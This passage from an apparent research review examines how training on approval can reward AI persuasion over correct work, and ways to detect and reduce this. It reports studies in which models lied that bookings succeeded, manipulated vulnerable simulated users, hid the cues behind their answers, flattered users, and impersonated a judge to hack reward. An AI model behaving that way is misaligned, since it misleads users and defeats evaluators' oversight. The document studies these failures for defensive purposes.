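Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that appeared in a trial, so a forbidden tactic increased the reward only if it raised the judge's belief by more than 0.3. Combining this penalty with the list of strategies in the prompt reduced misaligned strategies by more than half in both models. The researchers got the best results when they first fine-tuned the models on clean examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, with reductions of 72.1% for the smaller model and 60.5% for the larger.

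The penalty made the models less persuasive. The larger model's belief shift more than doubled without the penalty, but grew by 26% with the penalty and the strategy list, and by 48.5% with the clean examples as well. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. This may be partly because it counts each type of strategy only once per trial, so after the first invented fact, further ones add nothing to the penalty.

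The safeguard depends on the judge that applies it. Human reviewers agreed with that judge's labels 95% of the time, but they checked only 30 trials. The same language model also played the trial judge, so a policy could benefit from any weakness the two roles shared. But the trained policies showed similar patterns when the researchers tested them with a different model as trial judge.

More seriously, the penalty would probably miss the sawtooth explanation. Under the labelling instructions, an unjustified inference from real evidence is neither false information nor misrepresentation. The agent in the server example shows a genuine chart and draws the wrong conclusion from it. A labeller following the instructions would not flag this, even though this kind of persuasion changes how an evaluator reads evidence.

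### Feedback from users

Developers also train models on feedback from users, who are often less able than paid evaluators to check the work. The model may also have a good deal of information about these users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, so the experiment involved no real person's beliefs or ratings.

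In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also sometimes tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

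The first tactic gives the user a false fact about one job, as when an agent claims to have repaired the leak. The second may change what the user wants, or what they think the trip will be like. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the policy learned to discourage bookings instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did not reliably stop the harmful behaviour either, though it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests.

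Another setting bears more closely on causal beliefs. Simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked a chatbot for advice. Those who went ahead had a good short-term experience and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and more users went ahead. A person who received such advice might well form a false belief about what smoking does. But the researchers measured the users' actions and ratings, not their beliefs, and they describe this setup as unrealistic.

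The policy could also single out the users on whom manipulation worked. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and those users' background information hinted at this. The policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes and give everyone else sensible advice. The change would barely affect an average over all users. Paid evaluators are less exposed to this because a policy usually has no information about the person judging its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on evaluators in general.

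Carroll worked on both this experiment and the critique of Wen's. In the critique, Carroll and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that Wen's results show how much ordinary training with paid evaluators leads models to do so.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. More than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the starting model. In a marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering all became more common. Paltering means misleading someone with literally true statements, as the agent does when it offers the sawtooth remark as a general fact about memory. The study measured ratings and language, but it doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

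A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

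Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

This is evidence from real users that approval can mislead a developer, although OpenAI changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because a flattering reply can earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with what the user already believes, without changing any belief. OpenAI also reported no measurements of users' beliefs or trust in the model.

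## How to detect approval won by persuasion

Early users liked the GPT-4o update, so OpenAI got no warning from their approval. To find out whether a model has won approval by persuasion, a developer needs information beyond ratings, such as the true quality of the work, a measurement of what evaluators believe after reading an explanation, or evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Comparing approval with correctness

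As before, q is the share of jobs the policy gets right, and evaluators approve a share H of the right ones and F, the false positive rate, of the wrong ones. Then

approval = q × H + (1 − q) × F

With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the change in approval is

(q₁ − q₀) × (H₀ − F₀) + q₁ × (H₁ − H₀) + (1 − q₁) × (F₁ − F₀)

The q term is approval gained by doing more jobs correctly. The H term is approval gained because evaluators recognise more of the good work, and the F term is approval gained because they accept more of the bad work. Both persuasion and honest improvement can raise F.

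In an invented example, an agent does 100 server jobs. Before training, it gets 50 right, and evaluators approve 35 of those. Of the 50 it gets wrong, 20 have obvious faults, and evaluators approve 4 of them. The other 30 have subtle faults, and evaluators approve 16. One training run then teaches the agent to fix the obvious faults. Another makes its explanations more convincing without fixing any faults.

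| | Before training | After, with better work | After, with better explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs done correctly | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Jobs approved | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Wrong jobs approved | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| Change in approval of jobs wrong both times | – | 53% → 53% | 40% → 60% |

Approval rises by ten points in both runs, and the false positive rate rises too. For the agent that improved its work, the false positive rate rises because only subtle faults are left. The formula therefore attributes four of that agent's ten points to evaluators accepting more bad work, although the evaluators have not become easier to fool. Comparing only the jobs that both versions got wrong removes this effect, which is why Wen and colleagues calculated their false positive rates that way. The comparison matters most when a policy has become both more accurate and more persuasive, because approval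 and correctness then rise together, which can look like improvement in the work alone.

Even on matched jobs, the later version may make different mistakes that are harder to spot. To isolate the explanation, a developer can show the same wrong work to some evaluators with its explanation and to others without it, for both versions of the policy. The extra persuasion that came with training is then

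(F₁ with explanation − F₁ without) − (F₀ with explanation − F₀ without)

A developer needs about 95 independent judgements of wrong work from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in F from 40% to 60%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, the developer needs nearly 400 from each.

All of this requires trusted answers from a source that the explanations can't influence. If a senior engineer reads the agent's account of the sawtooth and marks the restart as a repair, the agent will appear more correct and the false positive will disappear from the count. Better sources would be a month of heavy use, a leak that the developer planted, or an expert who reads the code without the agent's summary. These take a lot of time and effort, so developers will tend to use them on work that is easy to check, and persuasion may be most common on the work they leave out.

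### Testing what the evaluator learned

Comparing an evaluator's approvals with the correct answers shows whether they approved bad work, but not whether they learned a false rule from it. To check for a false rule, a developer could measure the evaluator's causal beliefs, show them an explanation, measure the beliefs again and then ask for judgements on new cases without an explanation.

The belief questions should cover related beliefs as well as the verdict. Moore and colleagues asked 76 people about the claim under debate and a set of related beliefs, both before and after a conversation. In the server example, an evaluator could estimate how likely it is that the leak is gone, that a garbage collector produced the chart, and that the chart would change if somebody cancelled the nightly restart.

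The question about cancelling the restart matters because people can learn that two things go together without believing that one causes the other. Tešić and Hahn (2022) measured the two beliefs separately in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They told participants about Tom, who wanted a higher salary, and an invented AI system that predicted he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. All participants rated how strongly they expected employees with each feature to earn more, and whether they would advise Tom to acquire it in the hope of a raise.

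The explanations made people more willing to recommend such changes than the prediction alone did (p < 0.001), but did not significantly change what they expected of other employees (p = 0.36). The effect was fairly small, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 271 people. Asking people only what predicts a high salary would not have revealed this effect.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing version of the test on new cases. In the study, 160 participants classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They first classified six buildings alone. They then classified twelve with no help, with an AI's answer, or with the answer and either a correct or an incorrect explanation. Finally, they classified six new buildings alone. The AI's answers were always right. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible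 in the building but gave an account that did not fit its style.

People who read incorrect explanations did worse on the new buildings and described the styles less accurately. Comparing approval with correctness would have revealed no problem with the AI's answers, even though its explanations had taught people to misread buildings. The researchers deliberately prompted GPT-4o to write the incorrect explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them. The final test came right after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the harm lasted.

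People may learn little from an AI even when it argues for the right answer. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people discussed news items over a month with a chatbot that argued for the right verdict. Their accuracy was 21% higher with its help, but when they judged new items alone after a session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Unaided accuracy before the sessions did not change significantly, so the result is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill, but better evidence that people can be led to right answers without learning how to find them. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) found that explanations helped people classify images while the AI was present but led to no notable long-term transfer of knowledge.

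The choice of new cases can decide the result. An evaluator who has accepted the sawtooth rule will call every sawtooth chart healthy. If 80% of the sawtooth charts in the test come from garbage collectors, that evaluator gets 80% of them right and seems to have learned something, but the score drops to 20% if 80% come from nightly restarts. The cases should therefore resemble the work that evaluators will judge, including the policy's own work.

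Some cases should also give evaluators relevant information that the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found in an experiment with 752 people that showing an AI's reasoning made people trust and agree with it more, but rely less on what only they knew.

A good general explanation should improve evaluators' predictions on new cases, while a misleading one should raise approval and leave predictions unchanged or make them worse. But an accurate explanation can also leave predictions unchanged. If "I repaired the leak" is true, it should raise approval of that job, but evaluators would learn nothing from it about other servers. An explanation is suspect when it raises approval of wrong work without improving predictions.

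Researchers have tried the parts of this sequence separately, but no published study appears to have run all of it on a policy before and after training on approval.

### Predicting the model

A larger body of work tests whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the model to say that starfish swim too, and if it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) judges an explanation by whether it supports predictions about unseen inputs and whether those predictions match what the model does.

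The reader might have guessed right anyway, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation and divide by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, the normalised gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients who differ in one or two respects have heart disease. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain.

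The predictors in that study were language models, and people may benefit much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for humans is stronger than this result supports. Language models gained between 15 and 31 points on average on the same kind of task, but they could decline to guess, so some of that gain may have come from guessing more often.

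Some of Hong and Roth's participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Feeling helped by an explanation is also weak evidence that it helped. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* reports four experiments with 731 people. Participants judged explanations of what would have changed an AI's decision more helpful than explanations of what caused it, but they did not predict its decisions any more accurately.

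An evaluator can predict a model's answers without understanding the work. An explanation could help someone predict perfectly that the agent will call every sawtooth healthy, yet leave them wrong about which servers leak. Evaluators therefore need to be tested on which servers leak as well as on what the agent will say.

### Explanations that hide the basis of an answer

An explanation is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested this by adding a cue to a question, such as a suggested answer. When the cue changed the model's answer, they checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming less informative because the cues change newer models' answers less often.

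Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, used cues to study what a reward model encourages. In their "Math Book" setting, a small Llama model answered algebra questions with a prompt that contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In "BiasQA", it chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone in a named profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The reward model saw only the prompt and the response, so it couldn't tell whether the Llama model had followed the instruction. In Math Book, the reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones but lowered the score if the Llama model admitted using the solution, so using the solution without admitting it scored highest.

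The Llama model did some of this before any training. Having the solution available raised its accuracy by 18.1 points but changed how often it acknowledged the solution by only 1.6 points. The researchers then had it write 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the larger of two reward models scored highest. In Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The advantage from having the solution narrowed from 18.8 points to 15.0, which suggests that much of the improvement came from picking better answers in general. BiasQA gives clearer evidence of a problem, because the effect of naming the profession on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points.

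Their remedy gives the reward model evidence about whether a cue influenced the answer. They run each prompt again with the cue removed or replaced. If the answer changes, they take this as a sign that the cue influenced it, and they add a sentence to the response saying that the model used the solution or the stereotype. The reward model then scores the response with this sentence included. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the model gave the cued answer with the cue present and a different one without it.

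The researchers also trained the model on pairs of its own responses, the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the cued answer only when the cue was present and didn't acknowledge the cue. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority of 16 responses.

| Setting and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Confession if the answer changed | Confession in the stricter version |
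|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, smaller | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Math Book, larger | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, smaller | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| BiasQA, larger | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Ordinary training made unfaithful explanations more common in three of the four rows. It made them less common with the smaller reward model in BiasQA, so the effect depends on what the reward model scores poorly. The added confession worked well in BiasQA but hardly at all in Math Book, where the differences are within or close to the variation between training runs. One reason may be that the reward model favored correct answers with or without a confession of using the solution, so a correct answer with a confession could still score higher than an honest mistake.

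The method also requires a developer to know which cue to remove. When an agent schedules a restart because it can't find the faulty code, the developer has no obvious phrase to delete.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for influences on a model's answers that nobody planted. An AI investigator finds an odd response, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

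The researchers then tested three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI predict which edits would matter. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them as cause and effect. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to hide something. Wen's group similarly found that the probe that had caught sleeper agents failed on their own model.

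### Why faithfulness is not enough

If the agent really does treat a sawtooth chart as a sign of healthy memory, its explanation is faithful. The explanation would also pass a test like Ferreira's, because showing the agent a steadily climbing line would change its verdict. But the server still leaks, and an evaluator who accepts the explanation learns a false rule about servers.

Tešić and Hahn's explanations had the same property. They described the invented AI correctly, since the researchers had specified that an office plant would change its prediction. People still became more willing to advise Tom to buy one. This effect shrank (p = 0.01) when the researchers added a note that AI systems learn correlations and that their explanations don't show what causes a higher salary.

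An unfaithful explanation, one that misreports how the model reached its answer, can still teach the reader something true. For example, a model might guess that a program has a garbage collector, then write a sound argument that any engineer could check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness to the reader as separate qualities that need separate measurements. For an evaluator's world model, the main questions are whether the explanation is true of the world and whether the evaluator draws the right lesson from it.

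### Why a search for intent can miss the problem

A developer might instead look for signs that the model means to mislead, such as a plan in its written reasoning. That would catch only some cases, because selection can favour misleading explanations without any plan. In Ferreira's experiment with 16 responses, the more responses the reward model had to choose from, the more often the chosen one hid the model's use of the cue. The model can't have acquired a new intention, because choosing among responses doesn't change its weights. If a developer then trains on the chosen responses, the same selection makes concealment more common.

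Mayne and colleagues found little sign of deliberate concealment in their tests. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. But across the income questions, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to produce a misleading explanation than changing their race, sex or age. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning into words. A search for intent would miss such explanations, and would also miss the fabrications that the trained prosecutors failed to recognise as false.

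A developer can check what the reward model selects for before training begins. The policy writes 16 responses to each of a set of tasks with trusted answers, and evaluators judge the response the reward model scores highest and another picked at random. If the top-scoring responses win more approval than the random ones but are correct no more often, the reward already favours something other than good work. Showing evaluators the same work without its explanation would then show how much of the extra approval came from the explanation.

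## Ways to reduce the incentive

The most direct way to fix a reward that favours persuasion is to reward correct work, but this requires trusted answers, and developers rely on evaluators mostly where those are scarce. Among other remedies, path-specific objectives remove the reward for honest explanations along with the reward for persuasion, retraining leaves in place the reward for persuasion within a single response, and penalties on misleading strategies would probably miss the sawtooth explanation. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to expose a bad explanation before the evaluator decides, delay the rating until the results are known, correct for what the evaluator believed, and improve evaluators or explanations.

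### An opponent for the explanation

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI system attacks the first one's answer before the evaluator decides. Each system earns reward by winning. If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, misleading explanations will tend to lose, and training will make them rarer. The evaluator doesn't have to follow the whole argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the aim as letting the evaluator reject one false claim and treat that as evidence against the whole answer.

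Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe mixed early results for debate. Short debates about reading passages did not make judges more accurate. But when Khan and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and selecting for more persuasive debaters helped further. These debaters can quote evidence that the judge lacks. For example, an opponent with access to the server's log could quote the entry for each midnight restart. Debate has helped less when the judge can already see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

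In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people who already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the participant could question them. In others, one copy argued for a side picked at random, a setup called consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

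The paper's headline improvement of 15.2 points for people with mainstream beliefs is the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by about 7.5.

The consultancy sessions also show that an unopposed explanation can persuade judges whether it is right or wrong. Based on totals from the paper's session counts, the share of judges who agreed with the consultant's side rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. Because the two increases were about the same size, judges became no better at telling true claims from false ones.

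Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast with ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant judged one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it near 50%. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the answer after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

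### Disputed facts and causal accounts

A debate could settle a fact without changing the wider account that misled the judge. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this by having some participants read a debate about one subtopic and then answer a question about another. For example, a participant might believe that supersonic aircraft never existed. After the participant read a debate about US policy on such aircraft in the 1970s, the researchers would ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A participant who had learned only about the policy might still get this wrong.

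Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which is not significantly above chance (the 95% interval is 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because final accuracy was almost the same as when the question matched the debate. But the interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the data are compatible with both full carry-over and none. The false beliefs were also simpler than the sawtooth rule, because learning that supersonic aircraft existed does not require revising beliefs about cause and effect.

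Results for model judges were inconsistent. The researchers gave these judges a false general belief in their instructions and then showed them a debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Some of the difference may reflect how strictly each model follows instructions, since the researchers told the models both to hold the belief and to revise it for good reasons.

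Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory suggests that an opponent needs to do more than reinterpret the same evidence to correct a false causal account. If both sides only reinterpret the sawtooth chart, they can end in a stalemate that returns the evaluator to a prior of 0.5. The restart's estimated return then falls from 9.7 to 7, and a repair with a flat chart, at 8.4, ranks first again. But the same stalemate would also harm an honest explanation. If the agent did repair the leak and a garbage collector produces the sawtooth, the estimate would fall from 8.7 to 6, although the true return is 9.

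Evidence that distinguishes between the two accounts would work better, whether it comes from the log or from cancelling a restart and watching memory use. It would correct the evaluator's belief about this server. To avoid the same mistake on the next server, the evaluator would also have to learn when a sawtooth pattern in memory use is healthy and when it isn't.

A debater can also break a false argument into so many steps that even an honest opponent cannot find the faulty one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a theoretical answer in which one system divides the problem into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

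### When the AI is usually right

The consultants in these studies were wrong half the time, so people who trusted them did badly. An AI system that chooses its own answer may be right much more often, and it is then harder for debate to beat trusting the system. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone scored 75%. People who could talk to it scored 69%, and those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%.

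Recchia and colleagues know of no published test with human judges in which debate or any similar method beat a frontier model that argues for the answer it believes. Their debates had only one turn, so the pilot provides little evidence about longer ones, but it does show that beating a consultant that is wrong half the time is not enough. Both comparisons matter for training because a policy is usually right on tasks it can do but may be wrong nearly every time on tasks it cannot do.

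### Training with an opponent

All of these experiments used debate only to help someone judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a policy. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human evaluator.) A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward, r, was the share of votes that called its answer right. In the debate version, the policy also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned 1 − r.

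Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without trusted answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

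The critic also learned to persuade the judge, which favoured long critiques. In early runs without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing them. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate leads to this by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Instructing the critic to concede when a solution was right had no lasting effect, because it got more reward by objecting.

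With a weakened judge, the critic began to invent quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though its replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. Debate may therefore improve the work even if it rewards persuasion on both sides, as long as the two sides' tricks roughly cancel out.

When the judge compared two solutions side by side, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, the policy exploited it even faster than when the judge scored a single solution. A critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

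The experiment had no human evaluators, and mathematics suits debate unusually well because a wrong solution often contains a definite error that the critic can point out. Debate's effect on accuracy also depends on the judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

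### Rating the work after its consequences

An evaluator who waits a month before rating the server can see whether it crashed, rather than having to predict this from a chart. But waiting is slow, and bad work can do harm in the meantime. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences instead. A model predicts what the user will do and what will happen as a result, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the work.

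Simulating the outcome is meant to keep the evaluator's beliefs from affecting the rating. If the developer keeps the agent's explanation out of the simulator's input, the explanation can't change the simulator's predictions, even if it changes the evaluator's. A simulator whose input shows that the restart left the code unchanged might assign a 0.05 probability to the leak being fixed. The restart's average value over many simulations would then be 4.3, however convincing the explanation was.

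The researchers trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, who could not see the products' features. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature had a utility of −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When they trained Llama 2 on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. Training it instead on ratings made after a simulated outcome led to lower satisfaction (0.41) but higher utility (0.18).

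The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of Llama 3. After choosing, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether the item met their requirement and were allowed to return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
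| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they saw the outcome, so a developer could not have used immediate ratings to tell which one gave better advice. The study tested the finished chatbots on people, but another language model gave the ratings used in training. In a separate check, that model preferred the same chatbot as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios.

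### When the simulator shares the error

The theory behind *RLHS* allows the simulator to be wrong, provided that its mistakes do not depend on the policy's output. *RLHS* tested a weaker simulator by having Llama 2 simulate the outcomes of its own advice. Utility after training was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 achieved with a larger simulator and far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. But the outcome was mainly whether a product had a certain feature, so the test shows that a less accurate simulator can still help, but not what happens when the simulator is wrong about causes.

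Suppose the simulator has learned the sawtooth rule from programmers' forums and gives the leak a 0.95 chance of being fixed. The restart is then worth 9.7 with or without an explanation. The policy gains nothing by persuading the evaluator, but it still learns to schedule restarts because they score higher than the repair. After seeing repeated simulated months without a crash, the evaluator may come to believe the rule more firmly than they would have from the agent's explanation alone. If the simulator is also given the explanation before predicting, training again rewards persuasion.

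A simulation can also stop too soon. *RLHS* shows that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where the rewards are those for a single step and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A leak that takes three weeks to crash the server will not appear in a one-week simulation, however accurate it is.

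Evaluators also see the results of only the choice they made. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although a $770 model had them too. The customer got a machine that worked as promised and never learned about the cheaper one. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a server run for a month without trouble on nightly restarts does not see how it would have run after a repair.

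### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré propose accounting for the evaluator's beliefs when interpreting the ratings, without trying to change those beliefs. If someone praises the simulated robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, training should treat the praise as a reward for grasping the ball, not for stopping in front of it.

For each feature that the evaluator cares about, the ontology says how strongly it is really present in a piece of work, and the feature beliefs say how strongly the evaluator thinks it is present. With a value for each feature,

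true return = sum over features of value × true strength

rating = sum over features of value × believed strength

A developer who knows the believed strengths can infer the values from the ratings, then use the true strengths to calculate the true return.

The server example needs three features: whether the server runs, whether the leak is gone, and whether a repair interrupted the service. The evaluator here has accepted the sawtooth explanation, and the table includes an untouched server that everyone can see is leaking.

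| | Server runs | Leak gone (believed) | Leak gone (true) | Repair interruption | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched server | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Nightly restart | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Repair | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 8.4 |

The rating of the untouched server implies that a running server is worth 4. The restart's rating then gives a value of (9.7 − 4) / 0.95 = 6 for fixing the leak, and the repair's rating gives 8.4 − 4 − 0.9 × 6 = −1 for the interruption. Applying these values to the true features gives the correct returns, 4 for the restart and 9 for the repair. The evaluator was wrong about the restart, but their rating of it still helped to reveal what they wanted.

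Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the true return of every possible piece of work. Without the untouched server, the developer would have two ratings and three unknown values, and many combinations of values would fit. The ratings can also be insufficient when the evaluator never notices a feature. In one example from the paper, a person rates several blocks of code and misses the only security flaw. The ratings then contain no information about how the person values security flaws, so the system could learn a reward that favours them. Adding one block with a flaw that the person does notice solves this, even if they still miss the other flaw.

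Nobody can list all the features that a real evaluator has in mind, so Lang and Forré look for a belief model that can substitute for the evaluator's real one. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the other can. A model that covers the evaluator's real beliefs and is also complete leads to the correct returns.

Lang and Forré suggest building a model of the evaluator's beliefs from the internal activity of language models. A very capable model would recognise what is actually in the work. The evaluator's beliefs would be represented by a version of that model that sees only what the evaluator sees and understands it about as well. That version could be an earlier training checkpoint, or the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator. The developer would learn the values from the evaluator-like version and apply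 them to the capable model's features. They describe the proposal as preliminary and do not test it.

Modeling the evaluator's beliefs is difficult mainly because the agent's explanations keep changing them. Suppose the developer measured those beliefs before the agent began to explain its charts, and still assumes the evaluator gives the restart a 0.2 chance of fixing the leak. To account for a rating of 9.7, the developer would have to infer that fixing the leak is worth 28.5 and an interruption −21.25. A repair that needed two interruptions would then score −10, below the 4 for leaving the leak alone, although its true return is 8. An outdated belief model can therefore lead a policy to avoid good repairs.

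Treating the explanation as part of the evidence would help with the current task, but if evaluators remember a rule from it, their beliefs would need to be measured again. Training would also favor messages that exploit weaknesses in the belief model, because a message earns extra reward whenever it moves real evaluators further than the model predicts. The method corrects for beliefs alone, and beliefs accounted for only part of the effect measured in Shaheen and colleagues' trial.

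### Teaching the evaluator

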